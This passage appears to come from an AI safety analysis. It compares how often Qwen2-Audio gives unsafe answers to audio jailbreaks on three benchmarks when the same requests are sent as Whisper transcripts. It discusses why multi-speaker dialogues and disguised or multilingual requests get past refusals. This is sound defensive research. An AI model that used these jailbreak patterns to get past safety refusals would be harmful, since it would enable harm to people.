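Transcription is the most informative repair for identifying the cause, because it changes the medium without otherwise pushing the model to refuse. If Qwen2-Audio stops giving unsafe answers when it receives the spoken words as text, something about the audio input probably contributed to the failure. If it still gives unsafe answers, the failure also occurs with text.

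Liao and colleagues describe the set-up only as preprocessing with Whisper-large-v3. This seems to mean that Qwen2-Audio answered a transcript instead of the recording, but they don't specify whether the recording stayed in the prompt or whether the transcript identified different speakers. All three benchmarks consist of jailbreaks, so the results don't cover plain harmful requests read aloud.

The published rates and benchmark sizes give approximate counts. The last column shows the minimum number of recordings whose outcomes must have changed in the direction shown.

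| Benchmark | Recordings | Unsafe from speech | Unsafe after transcription | Minimum change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJailBench | 1,490 | 187 | 181 | 6 became safe |
| JALMBench | 946 | 158 | 294 | 136 became unsafe |
| SACRED-Bench | 1,364 | 579 | 43 | 536 became safe |

Transcription changes the unsafe rate in different directions across the three benchmarks, so pooling them would be misleading. The pooled rate falls from about 24% to 14%, which would suggest that transcription is a moderately good defence.

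On AJailBench, the number of unsafe answers barely changed, from 187 with speech to 181 with text. Guo and colleagues describe the benchmark's base recordings as text jailbreaks read by a speech synthesiser, so it makes sense that they also work as text. Most of these failures look like weaknesses in text safety that the model carries over to speech. But similar totals don't prove that the same requests failed both times. In principle, the 181 requests that failed as text could all be different from the 187 that failed as speech.

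On JALMBench, transcription nearly doubled the unsafe rate. The subsets used here include disguised and multilingual requests, which may be harder to interpret from audio. Whisper could have turned them into text that Qwen2-Audio interpreted more accurately, making the jailbreak more effective. This explanation agrees with the VoxSafeBench results for single-message jailbreaks. It also means better speech processing alone could make such a model less safe.

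SACRED-Bench shows the opposite pattern. At least 536 unsafe answers disappeared after transcription, so these failures depend on something in the recordings that the transcript doesn't preserve. They are the best evidence in this comparison for a failure specific to audio, but they don't prove that sound weakens the refusal signal. The recordings are dialogues between several speakers, and a plain transcript may merge their turns or omit overlapping speech. The model could then refuse because the harmful request is no longer disguised, or give a safe answer because Whisper missed the request.

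Not all audio-language models have this failure, either. Without any defence, Phi-4-Multimodal gave unsafe answers to 46.4% of the dialogues, whereas Ultravox gave almost none.

Two more versions of each dialogue would help explain the drop: an accurate written transcript with every speaker labelled, and a recording of the same words in a single voice. If Qwen2-Audio also answered the labelled transcript unsafely, the cause would be the dialogue's structure, which Whisper's transcript had removed. If it refused the labelled transcript but answered the single-voice recording, the cause would be how it handles speech. If it refused both, the jailbreak would depend on hearing several voices.
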